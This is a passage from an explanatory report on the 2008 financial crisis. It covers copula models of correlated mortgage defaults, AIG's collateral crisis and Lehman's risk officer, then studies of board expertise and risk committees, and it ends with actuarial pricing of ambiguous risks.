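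The crisis began with subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors the right to the repayments. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) describes the usual structure for dividing such a pool, a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), in which investors buy one of three layers, or tranches. The lowest tranche, about 5% of the pool, takes the first losses. The middle tranche takes the next 15%, and the senior tranche loses nothing until losses pass 20% of the pool. Rating agencies could therefore give the senior tranche their top rating, AAA, even when the loans themselves were much riskier.

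Whether the senior tranche deserved that rating depended on how likely a large share of the loans were to default together.

### The Gaussian copula

In 2000 David Li published a way to calculate this with a copula, a function that combines the separate default probabilities of many loans into a joint probability. Most banks used the Gaussian copula, which comes from the bell curve. Li's method also covers when each borrower defaults, but for a single period it works as follows:

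1. The analyst estimates each borrower's probability of default, for example 5%, from past defaults or market prices.
2. Each borrower gets a score, √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × ε. Z stands for the state of the economy and is the same for everyone, while ε is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores.
3. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold. For a 5% probability of default, the threshold is −1.645.
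4. The analyst works out how many borrowers default for each value of Z, weights the results by how likely each value is, and calculates the expected loss on each tranche.

Suppose a very large pool contains loans of equal size, each with a 5% chance of default, and lenders recover nothing from a borrower who defaults. If ρ is zero, almost exactly 5% of the loans default and the senior tranche is safe. If ρ is 0.05, the chance that more than 20% default is about 1 in 9,000. If ρ is 0.2, that chance is about 1 in 43, even though each loan is still 5% likely to default.

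The rating therefore depends heavily on ρ, which analysts often chose to make the model match current market prices. As the mathematician L.C.G. Rogers pointed out, a model fitted this way reproduces the market's prices even when they are badly wrong.

The method was popular because it was fast and easy to understand, and it needed only one correlation. By the end of 2004, the three main rating agencies were all using it.

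### Same correlation, different tails

Even an accurate correlation does not determine how likely extreme losses are to occur together. Donnelly and Embrechts showed this with two simulations of 5,000 points each. Each point has two values, such as the losses on two investments. In both simulations, each value follows a bell curve and the correlation between the two is about 0.7. The first simulation uses the Gaussian copula, and the second uses the Gumbel copula, which makes joint extreme losses more likely.

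| Points out of 5,000 | Gaussian copula | Gumbel copula |
|---|---|---|
| Both values beyond two standard deviations | 43 | 70 |
| Both values beyond three standard deviations | 1 | 5 |

Chance could strongly affect counts as small as 1 and 5, but the exact probabilities show a similar difference. On average, 5,000 points should include about 37 joint losses beyond two standard deviations under the Gaussian copula and 67 under the Gumbel. Beyond three standard deviations, the averages are about 1.1 and 4.0. Beyond four, a joint loss is between seven and eight times as likely under the Gumbel copula.

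The coefficient of tail dependence measures this difference. It is the limit of the probability that one loss is extreme given that the other is, as the threshold for "extreme" rises. For the Gaussian copula it is zero whenever the correlation is below 1, so very extreme losses become almost independent. For the Gumbel copula in this example it is 2 − √2, or about 59%.

A year of daily results gives an analyst very little tail data for choosing between the two models. In 250 days, the expected number of joint losses beyond two standard deviations is about 1.8 under one model and 3.4 under the other. The choice therefore rests largely on judgment, and it can change the estimated risk of a disaster several times over.

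Donnelly and Embrechts recommend comparing several models, including some that allow for joint extremes, but don't argue that the Gumbel copula is correct. They believe that many companies would have avoided senior tranches if they had made this comparison. That is plausible, but some products were too complicated for anyone to check properly. Banks also built CDOs out of the middle tranches of other CDOs. An investor checking 150 such tranches, with contracts of about 150 pages each, would have had to read about 22,500 pages.

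### Warnings before the crisis

A mathematician published a proof of the Gaussian copula's weakness in 1960. Embrechts mentioned it in a talk in New York in March 1999, and recalls that Li approached him during the coffee break to discuss using copulas for credit. In May 2005, rating agencies unexpectedly downgraded Ford and General Motors. Investors who had used the model to hedge their risks lost more because of those hedges, and a front-page Wall Street Journal article explained the model's limits.

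So professionals who used the formula in 2006 could have learned what was wrong with it, and an exam could have tested whether they had. An exam would have been less useful against the widespread belief that American house prices could only rise, because the examiners might have believed it too. The economist Joseph Stiglitz had warned in 1992 that banks that sold their mortgages on were ignoring two basic aspects of risk, correlation and the possibility that prices would fall.

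The Basel Committee had proposed new capital rules, known as Basel II, that gave banks' own risk models a larger role. In *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), Daníelsson, Embrechts and five colleagues told bank supervisors that these models treated market risk like the weather, as something a forecast could not change. In markets, people act on forecasts, so banks with similar models may all sell at once, as Taleb had also warned.

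The academics pointed to October 1998, when the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days. Many banks and hedge funds had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets, and they all tried to close these positions at once. The academics cited simulations in which capital rules based on value at risk (VaR) made price falls larger and longer, and could cause a collapse that would not otherwise have happened. They also warned that the models underestimated the chance of joint losses, and that nobody could really observe the quality of the rating agencies' estimates. They urged the Committee to "reconsider before it is too late".

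Much of this looks right in hindsight, particularly the points about joint losses and rating agencies, but the academics described a mechanism and did not predict when it would operate. The crisis was also a poor test of Basel II. For example, the European banks that bought protection from the insurer AIG were not yet under the new rules at the end of 2007.

People can also easily give such warnings too much credit, because they remember the ones that came true and forget the false alarms. Embrechts helped write both the 2001 warning and the 2010 defence of mathematicians, so he had some interest in showing that experts had spoken up. He and Donnelly do admit a failure of their own, putting "we did not know" alongside "we were not listened to", because academics had paid too little attention to how large the credit derivatives market had become.

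The 2001 argument also raises a problem for credentials, because teaching every member of a profession the same model may make each of them more competent but also make them more likely to sell at the same time.

### AIG's $527 billion of protection

American International Group (AIG) was an insurance company with about $1 trillion in assets. AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary of about 400 people, sold credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a particular bond or loan defaults. By the end of 2007, the subsidiary had sold protection on $527 billion of debt. Protection on $379 billion of this was sold mostly to help European banks reduce the capital they had to hold, and another $70 billion was corporate debt. The remaining $78 billion was in "multi-sector" collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), many of which contained subprime mortgages.

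AIG mostly sold protection on "super-senior" tranches, which lose money only after the AAA tranche below them is wiped out. In its 2006 accounts, AIG described the chance of having to pay as "remote, even in severe recessionary market scenarios". Forster (2010), an executive at the AIG unit that sold the protection, testified that the unit's model had made managers confident that any losses were extremely unlikely.

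But AIG could run out of money even if none of the bonds it protected defaulted. Many of the contracts required it to post collateral (cash or securities as a guarantee) if the bonds fell in price. Suppose a contract covered $100 million of bonds and AIG had to post collateral for any fall beyond 4%. If the bonds fell by 10%, AIG would post $6 million. If a rating agency then downgraded AIG, the contract might remove the 4% allowance, and AIG would owe another $4 million even if the bonds fell no further.

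Donnelly and Embrechts give the collateral AIG had posted at four dates:

| Date | Multi-sector CDOs | Other swaps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2007 | $2.7 billion | $0.2 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 31 March 2008 | $7.6 billion | $0.6 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 30 June 2008 | $13.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $13.8 billion |
| 30 September 2008 | $31.5 billion | $1.3 billion | $32.8 billion |

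The multi-sector contracts made up 15% of the protection AIG had sold but required 96% of the collateral in the last row. On Monday 15 September 2008, the three main rating agencies downgraded AIG. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) shows that the French bank Société Générale was demanding $9.8 billion that day, up from $4.3 billion the previous Friday. Together, the buyers of multi-sector protection were demanding $32.0 billion, and AIG was $12.4 billion short. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

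As of March 2009, AIG's swaps on super-senior tranches had produced no credit losses. Liquidity risk, the risk of running out of cash, brought the company down, and AIG had not modelled it until 2007. A different copula would not have fixed this, because a model of defaults doesn't show how much cash a company will need when prices fall.

### Was it only a shortage of cash?

AIG's executives continued to defend their judgment of the loans. Joseph Cassano, who had run the unit until early 2008, said in *Testimony of Joseph J. Cassano Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010) that AIG would have had few, if any, realized losses on the swaps if the government had not unwound them. AIG's chief risk officer, Robert Lewis, believed that the CDOs were fairly conservative and could have recovered with time, according to Insurance Journal's *Financial Crisis Panel Hears from AIG’s Cassano,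 Goldman’s Lewis* (2010).

McDonald and Paulson tested this defence by following the CDOs that a Federal Reserve vehicle bought when it ended the swaps. By October 2014, 59% of these securities had write-downs, which came to 12% of the original face value. These figures contradict the claim that the securities were safe, but they don't measure what AIG would have lost, because they cover each security as a whole and not only the part AIG had protected.

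The executives were partly right, though, because the prices of late 2008 implied larger losses than eventually occurred. The Federal Reserve vehicle bought the CDOs for about 47% of their face value and had earned a 35% return by the time it sold them. But AIG had underestimated both the defaults and its need for cash, and it needed the cash years before most of the write-downs appeared.

AIG also lost money on mortgages through its life insurers, which lent out bonds in exchange for cash. A central unit invested the cash, mostly in securities that depended on house prices or loan defaults. Borrowers of the bonds could usually ask for their cash back within a month, and on 15 September alone AIG had to pay out $5.2 billion. McDonald and Paulson put the life insurers' losses for 2008 at about $21 billion. Without the rescue, eight of the eleven largest would have ended the year with negative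 capital.

In 2005, the head trader at AIG Financial Products became concerned about lending standards, and at the end of the year Cassano agreed to stop protecting new CDOs that contained subprime loans. He left the existing swaps unhedged because he believed the older loans were sound. Meanwhile, AIG's securities lending unit was buying mortgage investments faster than before. A chief risk officer is supposed to notice when one part of a company is moving into a market that another part is leaving because of its risks.

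### Did an actuary sign off?

No actuarial sign-off appears to have covered the swaps. Cassano described how AIG approved each one:

1. A credit officer at Financial Products analysed the deal.
2. Gary Gorton, a consultant, worked with the unit's analysts and used a "sophisticated actuarial model" to decide how large a loss the lower tranches should absorb before AIG had to pay.
3. A credit risk officer at the parent company reviewed a detailed memorandum.
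4. For almost every deal, the parent's Credit Risk Committee gave final approval. Its members included the chief financial officer, the head of enterprise risk and the chief credit officer.

Gorton was a finance professor, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that Congress set up to investigate the crisis. The *Hank Greenberg Fact Sheet on AIGFP*, which defends AIG's former chief executive, says the risk management department signed off on most of the unit's contracts. None of these accounts of the approval process mentions an actuary giving a professional opinion. That doesn't prove that no actuary gave one, but probably none did, because US regulators require actuarial opinions from insurers, and Financial Products wasn't an insurer.

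The swaps resembled insurance, but the law barred state insurance regulators from overseeing them. If the swaps had been regulated as insurance, AIG would have had to hold adequate capital and could not have agreed to post collateral, according to Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG's Failure* (2011). The restriction on collateral would have removed the immediate cause of AIG's cash shortage.

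The federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had some authority over the unit. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, the office did a limited review of the swaps, concluded that the risk was too small to measure, and postponed a closer look. Goldman Sachs first demanded collateral a week later.

The case shows that a reserved role protects a company only if the law extends it to the dangerous part of the business. But an appointed actuary might not have stopped the swaps. One who estimated only the expected defaults from 2004 data might well have agreed that a small reserve was enough. The law did require the life insurers to have appointed actuaries, and AIG still invested the cash from their bonds in mortgages. It is unclear whether any of those actuaries objected.

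### The risk manager of the year

Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, apparently did object. She had a doctorate in economics and had worked as a Federal Reserve economist and a mortgage trader. Risk magazine named her bank risk manager of the year for her work in 2005, when Lehman overhauled its risk management and installed new systems to meet a regulator's capital rules. Her department had grown to 170 people, 50 of whom had joined that year.

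Mark Williams, a Boston University lecturer who wrote a book on Lehman, told CFO magazine that Antoncic then warned the chief executive, Dick Fuld, that the company was taking too much risk. He said senior managers ignored her warnings and removed her from the post in 2007. Her replacement, Lehman's chief financial officer Chris O'Meara, had no formal training in risk management, according to Williams. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008.

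Williams's account is second-hand, and knowing that Lehman went bankrupt makes it easy to assume Antoncic was right all along. If the account is accurate, though, another qualification probably wouldn't have helped her. The award recognised her systems and staff, but neither gave her the power to stop a trade.

Other risk officers also saw trouble coming. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that in late 2006, senior risk officers at the five largest investment banks, including Lehman, told the Securities and Exchange Commission that they expected more subprime lenders to fail. At Goldman Sachs, managers acted on an internal risk report the day after the chief financial officer and chief risk officer received it. Determining whether powerful risk officers generally reduce losses would take a statistical comparison of many banks, not just Lehman and Goldman.

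An American property insurer must tell the regulator when it replaces its appointed actuary. A similar rule would have made it harder for Lehman to remove its risk officer quietly, but it would have protected her only if the regulator had taken her side in the dispute.

### Would actuaries have done better?

Many actuaries thought the crisis would have done less damage if more of them had been involved. W. James MacGinnitie gave ten reasons for this view in *Risk Management* (2008), a collection of essays that the Society of Actuaries published with two other actuarial societies. He argued that actuaries know extreme losses are more common than a bell curve implies, and that they ask whether a company has relaxed its standards for accepting customers. He also cited the profession's documentation rules and discipline.

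At the Casualty Actuarial Society's annual meeting that November, Don Mango asked whether any licensed professional had given an opinion on the value of the mortgage securities. InsuranceNewsNet's *Over-Reliance On Models One Lesson Of Subprime Crisis* (2008) reports that he proposed copying the actuarial profession's whole framework, including its standards and discipline, into the credit markets. Another speaker, David Ingram, said the models had left out smaller down payments, riskier borrowers, new kinds of loan terms and the possibility of a nationwide problem. Asking about these doesn't require advanced mathematics, and an actuary's training in pricing insurance might well have prompted the questions. But AIG's head trader, who was not an actuary, had also asked about lending standards.

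One of the essays, by Louise Francis, provides figures for testing the claim. Francis took foreclosure rates for subprime loans made in each year from 1999 to 2007 and applied the chain-ladder method, which actuaries use to estimate insurance claims that have yet to emerge. The method assumes that foreclosures on new loans will grow over time in the same proportions as those on older loans. By the end of 2007, about 12.8% of the loans made in 2006 had gone into foreclosure. Judging by earlier loans, the final share would be about 2.9 times as high, so Francis projected 37%. For loans made in 2007, Francis projected 54% after correcting for the method's weakness with very recent data.

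Francis calculated these alarming figures after the crisis had begun. With only the data that existed at the end of 2005, the same method projects that about one in six of that year's loans would end in foreclosure, compared with about one in four of the loans made in 1999. An actuary who trusted this result would have concluded that subprime lending had become safer. A year later, the method would have projected foreclosure for roughly 35–45% of loans made in 2006, depending on whether the actuary applied Francis's correction.

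So the method could have given a useful warning in early 2007, before most banks had recognised their losses. That warning would have come too late for AIG, which had sold most of its swaps before 2006. At the time, rising house prices were hiding the problem, because borrowers who couldn't pay could refinance or sell. To warn AIG in time, an actuary would have had to look past the foreclosure data and ask what would happen when prices stopped rising.

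Larry Rubin and Xiaokai Shi, writing in the same collection, were less confident than MacGinnitie. They criticised a standard that insurers themselves were adopting, under which a company holds enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. They calculated that an insurer relying on historical default data would hold capital equal to 0.65% of an A-rated bond's value, whereas the returns investors demanded on such bonds implied 2.65%. Part of the gap reflected costs other than default, as they acknowledged, but they thought another part compensated investors for dangers missing from the historical record.

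### Losses on variable annuity guarantees

Life insurers employ many actuaries, so their results are a good test of MacGinnitie's claim. A variable annuity puts the customer's savings into investment funds that rise and fall with the market. Before the crisis, American insurers competed by adding guarantees, such as a promise that customers could eventually withdraw at least what they had paid in, however badly the funds did.

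The guarantee costs the insurer max(G − F, 0), where G is what the customer has paid in and F is what the fund is worth when the guarantee falls due. Equitable Life gave away the same kind of option with its pensions, and in both cases selling more policies doesn't spread the risk. American share prices fell by about 38% in 2008, so a customer who had put $100,000 into shares at the start of the year would have had about $62,000 at the end. If the guarantee fell due then, the insurer would have been about $38,000 short. With 100,000 such customers, the shortfall would have been about $3.8 billion.

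Most of the guarantees were not due for years, so insurers mainly had to set aside more money, at a time when raising capital was very expensive. In another of the 2008 essays, James Ramenda reported that life insurers' share prices had fallen by more than half that year, and expected the industry to need government capital. In 2009 the Treasury invested $3.4 billion in Hartford and $950 million in Lincoln National, both large sellers of variable annuities. Both companies had also lost money on their own investments, so those sums don't measure the cost of the guarantees.

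Actuaries had learned something since Equitable. Insurers generally charged for these guarantees, and many bought derivatives that gained value when markets fell. Ramenda also noted that no major life insurer had reported difficulty paying claims. But less than a decade after Equitable's closure, several companies with plenty of qualified actuaries had promised more than they could comfortably afford in a bad market. Managers and sales departments also influenced how generous the guarantees were, so the actuaries may not deserve all the blame. For the same reason, hiring more actuaries might not have been enough to restrain the banks.

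## Did banks with more expert boards or stronger risk officers lose less?

In most of the statistical studies, banks with more financial experts on their boards lost more in the 2008 crisis, while banks with stronger risk management lost less. Neither pattern proves cause and effect. After the crisis, US law required larger banks to set up risk committees and appoint chief risk officers. Banks that did so only because of the law don't appear to have become safer.

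These studies cover dozens or hundreds of banks, so they are less open to hindsight than the stories of Lehman and AIG. But the researchers had no direct measure of judgment, so they used substitutes, such as a director's occupation or a risk officer's pay.

### Financial experts on the board

*Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010) covers US commercial banks, savings institutions and investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets, with between 193 and 322 institutions in each year from 2003 to 2008. It counts an independent director as a financial expert if that person worked in a financial institution, held a finance job such as treasurer in another company, invested professionally, or taught finance or a related subject. On average, experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008. More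 than a fifth of the institutions had no financial experts among their independent directors.

The average institution's shares lost about 40% over 2007 and 2008. Institutions with experts in a quarter of their independent board seats returned about 7 percentage points less than those with no experts but similar size, capital and market risk. Among the larger half of the sample, the gap was about 12 points. When Minton and colleagues also adjusted for property loans, deposits and mortgage securities, the gap shrank to about 9 points among larger institutions and became too small to distinguish from chance in the full sample.

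Banks with more expert directors held no larger share of property loans than other banks at the end of 2006, so the experts hadn't obviously misunderstood the housing market. But their banks' share prices had been more volatile before the crisis, and the larger banks among them had less capital to absorb losses. Across the full sample, banks with more experts had also earned higher returns in 2006. Minton and colleagues think the experts favoured risks that benefited shareholders while times were good.

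Government guarantees can make a bad bet attractive to shareholders. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, funded by $95 of insured deposits and $5 of shareholders' money. It can take a bet with an equal chance of gaining $10 or losing $15, which loses $2.50 on average. The shareholders gain $10 if the bet succeeds but lose only their $5 if it fails, because the deposit insurer pays the other $10. On average, the shareholders gain $2.50. A director who understands finance is more likely to notice this, and one who puts shareholders first may vote for the bet.

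The study's main weakness is that banks choose their directors. A bank that already wanted more risk may have recruited financiers who then had little influence on what happened. Boards changed too slowly for the researchers to compare each bank with itself over time. The definition of an expert also matters. Minton and colleagues note that Fernandes and Fich got very different results when they measured expertise by directors' average years of banking experience.

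### German cooperative banks

Shareholder pressure is a less convincing explanation for what happened at German cooperative banks, which have no listed shares and face no threat of takeover. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, followed the 200 largest from 2004 to 2009. These banks do similar business under the same rules, so differences between their boards should be easier to detect. The researchers sorted the banks into four groups of 50 by the share of experts on the supervisory board:

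| Share of experts | Average share | Provisions for bad loans | Return on equity | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 76.5% | 3.14% of loans | 10.9% | 19.1 |
| Second | 54.9% | 2.70% | 12.4% | 22.2 |
| Third | 39.9% | 2.59% | 13.5% | 24.5 |
| Lowest | 19.8% | 2.22% | 12.0% | 25.1 |

The stability score estimates how far a bank's profits would have to fall to wipe out its capital, measured in standard deviations of its usual profits. A higher score means a safer bank. After adjusting for size, growth and location, the researchers found that banks with 10 percentage points more experts on their boards had provisions about 0.12 points higher. Their profits were not significantly different, so the extra risk didn't appear to raise profits. The result for stability was weaker and disappeared in a sample without mergers.

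However, Froneberg and colleagues defined expertise very loosely. They counted every self-employed person, such as a bakery owner, as an expert, partly because German law requires merchants to keep accounts. Self-employed people held about 40% of the board seats. The researchers suspect that overconfident entrepreneurs encouraged risky lending, but they didn't measure overconfidence. They also couldn't rule out that some banks recruited experts because the banks were already in trouble, although most board members had joined before the crisis.

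They also describe a study with contrary evidence. Hau and Thum scored the board members of 29 large German banks on 14 biographical criteria, including education, and found that banks with more competent boards were less fragile. The sample was small, but the measure was closer to what an exam tests than a list of occupations is.

Germany tightened its rules in 2009 so that the financial regulator could dismiss board members who lacked the necessary knowledge. But the authorities presumed that mayors and district administrators who held a seat by law had this knowledge.

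### Risk officers with rank and pay

Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked at risk management instead of the whole board. Their sample was 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index from six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or equivalent
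- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board committee responsible for risk had banking and finance experience
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

They weighted the six facts using a standard statistical method that finds the combination accounting for the most variation between banks. Some pay figures were approximate, because companies had to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives. If the risk officer wasn't one of them, the researchers assumed the officer earned just less than the fifth.

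They measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had tail risk 5% to 13% lower the following year, depending on the method. That would reduce the average fall from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. In 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had tail risk about 11% lower. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. The results for tail risk and share returns held when the researchers added ten investment firms, including Lehman.

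A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, without the officer causing the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in culture between banks. They also looked at how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, around the time of the Russian financial crisis. They assumed that these changes would influence a bank's own risk management and affect its later losses only through that influence. The results held, but the assumption is debatable because banks of similar size often do similar business. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't be the whole explanation.

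Some of their evidence suggests that culture does matter. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they didn't strengthen it more than other banks did.

The study is also less informative about disasters than the term "tail risk" implies. The worst 5% of trading days are about a dozen days a year. A bank that does well on those days could still, like Taleb's trader, be exposed to a much rarer and larger loss.

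### Whom the risk officer reports to

A risk officer who reports to the chief executive may find it hard to object to the chief executive's plans. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) tested whether this mattered by comparing 2006 data on 372 US banks with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Neither having the risk officer on the executive board nor having a risk committee made a significant difference to returns.

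They also found out who the risk officer reported to at 85 mostly larger banks. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower.

These differences are very large, but they come from only seven banks in the first group and six in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 7 to 41 points, and a few unusual banks could have produced much of the effect. The seven boards may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers didn't measure.

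Among the same 85 banks, having a committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting per year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those figures, a bank with a committee would have done better than a bank without one only if the committee met at least seven times a year, and the average committee met about four times. Only about 20 of the banks had a committee, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but they are consistent with the idea that a committee is useful only if it does some work.

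Ellul and Yerramilli split their index to try to separate the risk officer's power from the board's oversight. Higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with a better-paid risk officer, while lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher share returns were associated mainly with an experienced and active board committee. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither part alone was significantly related to tail risk. Their study is therefore better evidence for strong risk management as a whole than for powerful risk officers in particular.

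### What happened when the law required it

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee. Rules under the act required those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. Some banks already had both, so researchers could compare them with banks that had to change.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison with data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Among the banks that the act covered, 14 had no risk committee when it passed and 38 had one, while four had no risk officer and 19 had one. The researchers measured how much risk changed in each group, then subtracted one change from the other. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the end of the crisis.

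The new committees had no detectable effect on the volatility of banks' shares. The new risk officers appeared to raise daily volatility by 0.4 percentage points, or 23% of the median.

The second result is probably misleading. Suppose daily volatility fell from 3.0% to 1.5% at banks that already had a risk officer, and from 2.4% to 1.3% at banks that had to appoint one. Subtracting the first group's change from the second's gives −1.1 − (−1.5), or +0.4 points, even though volatility fell in both groups and ended lower at the banks with new officers. Something like this seems to have happened, since risk had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had risk officers or committees and so had further to fall. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer significant.

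They also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold and again found no effect from a committee. Too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to repeat the test for risk officers. The researchers excluded banks that failed or were bought, so the sample may be missing some of the worst outcomes.

Other researchers followed US banks from 2003 to 2018 and reached a similar conclusion. Risk did not fall at banks that created a committee after the act. Banks that had chosen to create one earlier had lower tail risk afterwards, although their shares were more volatile overall. These voluntary committees did better when more of their members had relevant expertise. If half the members had it, bad loans were lower by about 0.25% of assets, a large difference when the average was about 0.5%. At banks that created a committee after the act, more expertise went with higher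 loan losses and higher profits.

### Why the results differ

Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong risk management tended to have lower risk, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no benefit from requiring it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong risk management was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether certain posts and committees existed. Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief credit officer with company-wide duties as a risk officer, so by 2008 every bank in their sample had one. The banks still differed in how much they paid that officer and how active their committees were, and a bank can obey the law without changing either.

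A board that chooses to create a committee because it wants to restrain its managers is likely to give it real work, whereas a board that is required to have one may not. Some boards may also have had good reasons not to want a committee. For example, a bank that mainly lends to local households can follow most of its risks through its ordinary accounts. In interviews after the reform, committee chairs estimated that regulatory matters took up about half their meeting time.

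A third reason is that the samples were small. Ellul and Yerramilli found an effect of between 5% and 13%, and a comparison based on 14 new committees, or four new risk officers, could easily miss an effect that small. The evidence after the reform is therefore a good reason to doubt that compulsory committees greatly reduce risk, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that banks took on more risk, judging by their use of derivatives, after hiring a chief risk officer between 1995 and 2010. They attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks elsewhere. A company that employs certified risk experts might also take more risks.

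### Expertise and authority

A risk officer can have the expertise to recognise a danger but lack the authority to make the company act on it, as was apparently the case at Lehman. Directors have some authority because they can vote. The expert directors in Minton and colleagues' sample therefore had at least some of both, but their banks still did worse.

If the explanation about shareholders is right, those directors recognised the risks and accepted them, so teaching them more about tail risk wouldn't have changed their minds. A professional code can impose a duty to someone other than the shareholders, and that duty might have changed their minds, but none of these studies tested whether that works.

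Expert boards may also have relied too much on their own expertise in place of risk management. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more financially experienced independent directors had weaker risk management. Minton and colleagues adjusted for whether a bank had a risk officer and a risk committee, but not for how strong they were. Some of the losses associated with expert boards may therefore have come from weak risk management.

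These studies support authority somewhat more than expertise, mainly because of the results on pay, rank and reporting lines. But the two are hard to separate, since Ellul and Yerramilli's index includes committee members' experience. The results for voluntary committees also suggest that expertise can help when experts are responsible for overseeing risk. Experts with a general board seat have no such specific duty and may care more about growth. This would explain why expertise went with larger losses in some studies and smaller ones in others, but no one has tested it by comparing the same kind of expert in both positions.

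### Did any study test a credential?

None of these studies compared banks whose risk officers held the FRM or an actuarial qualification with banks whose risk officers didn't. The closest is a side test by Aebi and colleagues, who had found that banks with more current or former finance executives on the board tended to do worse. They widened the group to include certified public accountants, holders of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) credential, fund managers and finance professors. The relationship stayed negative but was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. The test can't isolate the effect of credentials because it groups people who passed professional exams with people who simply worked in finance.

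The study of banks from 2003 to 2018 has a similar limitation. Its measure of expertise included experience as a finance chief or on another company's risk committee, as well as a business or finance degree. These studies therefore do not test the central claim for certification, that people who pass the exams and accept the discipline judge large risks better than similar people who don't.

A researcher could test part of this claim by recording which banks had a risk officer with a credential in 2006 and comparing their losses with those of other banks. Returns during the crisis had a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points across the 372 banks in Aebi and colleagues' sample. If 37 of those banks had employed a risk officer with the credential, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 17 points. It would probably miss a difference of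 5 points, which would still be valuable to a bank. Adding more banks would make the test more sensitive, but they would all have gone through the same crisis, so the test might show only whether people with the credential had been right about American mortgages.

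## How do actuaries and insurers judge dangers with no loss record?

Actuaries charge much more to cover a danger when its probability is uncertain, even if their best estimate of that probability is the same. Surveys suggest that underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts, and reinsurers also charge more for uncertainty. These surveys are better evidence of caution than of accuracy, because the researchers supplied the estimate and asked only for a price. The best evidence on accuracy comes from hurricanes, nuclear accidents, terrorism and cyber attacks, which insurers covered with few or no comparable claims. AI agents have no closed claims histories yet either, as Xu, Dai and colleagues note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026).

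### Pricing a computer warranty

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, surveyed the 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society who lived in North America. They described a warranty that would pay $100 to repair any computer in which a certain part failed within a year, and asked for the lowest price per computer the actuaries would recommend, excluding expenses. They received 469 usable answers to this question, from actuaries with almost 14 years of experience on average.

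Each actuary saw one of 24 versions. The manufacturer expected to sell either 10,000 or 100,000 computers, and the chance of failure was 0.1%, 1% or 10%. In half the versions, the computers failed independently. In the rest, a manufacturing flaw meant that if one failed, they all would. The experts either agreed on the probability or disagreed so much that the actuary should have no confidence in it. When the experts disagreed, the actuary still received a best estimate, which was the same figure that other actuaries received as a known probability.

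When failures were independent, the expected loss averaged 85% of the quoted price if the probability was known and 56% if it was ambiguous. When all the computers would fail together, the averages were 60% and 36%. A ratio of 85% corresponds to a price about 1.2 times the expected loss, and a ratio of 36% to a price about 2.8 times.

The median answers for 100,000 computers, which Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros published in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (1993), convert to these prices per computer:

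| Chance of failure | Expected loss | Independent, known | Independent, ambiguous | All fail together, known | All fail together, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

At a 1% chance of a shared failure, ambiguity raised the median price about ninefold. The higher price, $11.11, would equal the expected loss only if the true chance were about 11%. Each median comes from 14 to 22 actuaries, so the exact multiples are unreliable, but ambiguity raised the price in every row.

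### Was the extra charge justified?

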